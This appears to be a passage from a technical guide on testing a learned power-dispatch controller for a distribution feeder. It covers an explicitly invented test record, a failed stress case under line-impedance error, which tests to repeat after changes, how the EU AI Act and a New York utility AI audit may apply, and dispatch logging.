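The feeder, the controller and every figure in this example are invented. The feeder serves 640 customers and has 60 solar plants, four batteries and three switches. The learned controller sends a dispatch every five minutes, and a bisection repair corrects it when necessary. Each stress case runs for an hour in one-minute steps, and a case fails if any limit is broken. Upper confidence limits are at the 95% level.

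| Item | Result | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Load 0.9–6.2 MW; solar 0–4.8 MW; substation 1.00–1.02 pu; at most one switch changed from normal; readings under 2 minutes old | Fallback outside these conditions | Yes |
| Limits and tolerances | Every customer at 0.95–1.05 pu, tolerance 0.0005 pu; lines at 100% of rating, tolerance 0.1% | Fixed before testing | Yes |
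| Existing control, simulated year | Violations on 19 of 365 days | For comparison | n/a |
| Learned controller, same year | Violations on 3 of 365 days, upper limit 2.1%; 11 of 105,120 intervals; largest 0.003 pu | Upper limit below 3% of days | Yes |
| Stress: evening peak with new heat pumps | 0 of 300 fail, upper limit 1.0% | Upper limit below 5% | Yes |
| Stress: high solar, low load | 2 of 300 fail, upper limit 2.1% | Upper limit below 5% | Yes |
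| Stress: meters frozen for 30 minutes | 6 of 300 fail, upper limit 3.9% | Upper limit below 5% | Yes |
| Stress: line impedance 20% above records | 34 of 300 fail, upper limit 15%; largest 0.009 pu | Upper limit below 5% | **No** |
| Worst-case bound | None; an attack with 500,000 power flows found 0.004 pu | Attack finds less than 0.005 pu | Yes |
| Repair | Acts on 6.4% of dispatches; median 9 ms, slowest 0.9 s; 2 time-outs at the 1 s limit | Fewer than 10 time-outs a year | Yes |
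| Laboratory test | Three inverter models, covering 52 of 60 plants | Other 8 plants stay on local control | Yes |
| Parallel run | No calculated violation in 60 days, upper limit 4.9% | Upper limit below 5% of days | Yes |
| Fallback | Local voltage rule after 6 minutes without a command; worked in 50 of 50 deliberate cut-offs | No failures | Yes |

Pooling the stress cases would hide the failure. Across all four groups, the controller fails 42 of 1,200 cases, or 3.5%, with an upper limit of 4.5%, which is below the 5% requirement. But it fails more than one case in ten when the line data are wrong. Similarly, the best policies that Pan and colleagues trained for the 141-bus feeder passed under training conditions but failed when the voltage band narrowed.

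The project can continue despite the failed line. The utility can use the parallel run to compare measured and calculated voltages on each branch. If the impedances prove to be within 5% of the records, it can repeat the stress group with a 5% error. Otherwise it can correct the records or make the repair enforce a stricter voltage limit. A stricter limit is quicker but may be expensive, since lowering it from 1.05 to 1.04 pu on the one-line feeder cuts the largest permitted solar output by 21%. Until the line passes, the reasonable decision is to keep the controller in the parallel run, or to give it the narrow authority described above on branches whose data the utility has confirmed.

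Deploying without a worst-case bound deserves a separate decision, because the largest possible violation may exceed the 0.004 pu that the attack found. An operator who accepts that risk relies on the fallback and the feeder's protection to limit the consequences.

### Changes that require a new test

The record applies to one version of the network weights, one feeder and one set of limits. A utility can decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

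| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new line, or a switch arrangement outside the permitted list | Offline scoring, stress groups, attack and simulated year |
| More solar plants, batteries or chargers than the tests covered | Offline scoring, stress groups, attack and simulated year |
| A new inverter model or new inverter firmware | Laboratory test |
| A different voltage limit or regulator setting | Offline scoring, stress groups, attack and simulated year |
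| New meters or communication links | Laboratory test with delays, short parallel run |
| Retraining, or any other change to the weights | All offline tests and the simulated year, then a short parallel run |

New devices can affect a controller even if it does not command them, because they change the voltages it has to manage. Adding devices that it does command can also cause failures, as happened when the number of battery agents rose from three to six. A retrained network may fail in conditions where its predecessor passed, so a better average result is not enough to justify deploying it. Retraining may take only minutes, so the simulated tests are worth automating.

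### What authorities ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, event logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act (Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply.

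The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered through regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation also redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under its recitals, performance optimisation and automation alone are not safety functions.

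It can be unclear whether a learned dispatch controller meets this definition. If its provider intends it only to reduce losses, it has no safety function. But an infeasible dispatch can damage appliances or overheat a line, which may satisfy the part of the definition about failure. A controller sold to prevent overvoltage is more likely to count as a safety component under either part.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not settle the question. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists anomaly detection for critical grid functions as high-risk and demand forecasting as not high-risk where other systems handle safety. The Commission's examples also treat a forecast of grid imbalances as not high-risk, although an error could lead to poor dispatch. None of the electricity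 examples is a controller that sets devices automatically. The nearest comparison is road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk and one that only analyses traffic flow is not. This suggests that direct control matters to the classification. The Commission published the draft in May, before the new definition became law, so the examples may change.

McCann FitzGerald notes that the electricity category applies only if the operator is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation's recital on design changes does not mention retraining, so a utility that plans to retrain its controller regularly should settle with its regulator whether retraining ends the exemption.

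On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of AI use by electric, gas and water utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities had 60 days to file an inventory of every AI system in their operations, along with their policies and procedures. The Commission will judge these against common AI governance frameworks. The order's definition, given in the longer text in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, covers systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so a learned dispatch controller would clearly belong in the inventory. The article names outage prediction, usage forecasts, vegetation inspection and finding spare connection capacity as uses, but not dispatch. The order lists "functional brittleness" as a risk, which is close to the failure under changed conditions that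 stress tests look for, but the reported requirements include no test of feasibility.

Utilities may also struggle to explain what their AI systems have done. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who doubts that most utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons after the event. The article discusses demand forecasting and maintenance planning, but the problem would be more serious for dispatch, because an engineer investigating a damaged appliance needs to know which command the inverter received.

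For each dispatch interval, the utility can easily record the measurements with their arrival times, the versions of the neural network and feeder model, the proposed dispatch, the result of the check, the repaired dispatch, the commands sent, the devices' replies and the voltages measured afterwards. Even at 5,000 eight-byte numbers per interval, a year of five-minute dispatches takes about 4.2 GB. An engineer can rerun the same software on the stored inputs to find out whether a violation came from the neural network, the repair, the feeder data or a device that did not carry out its command.
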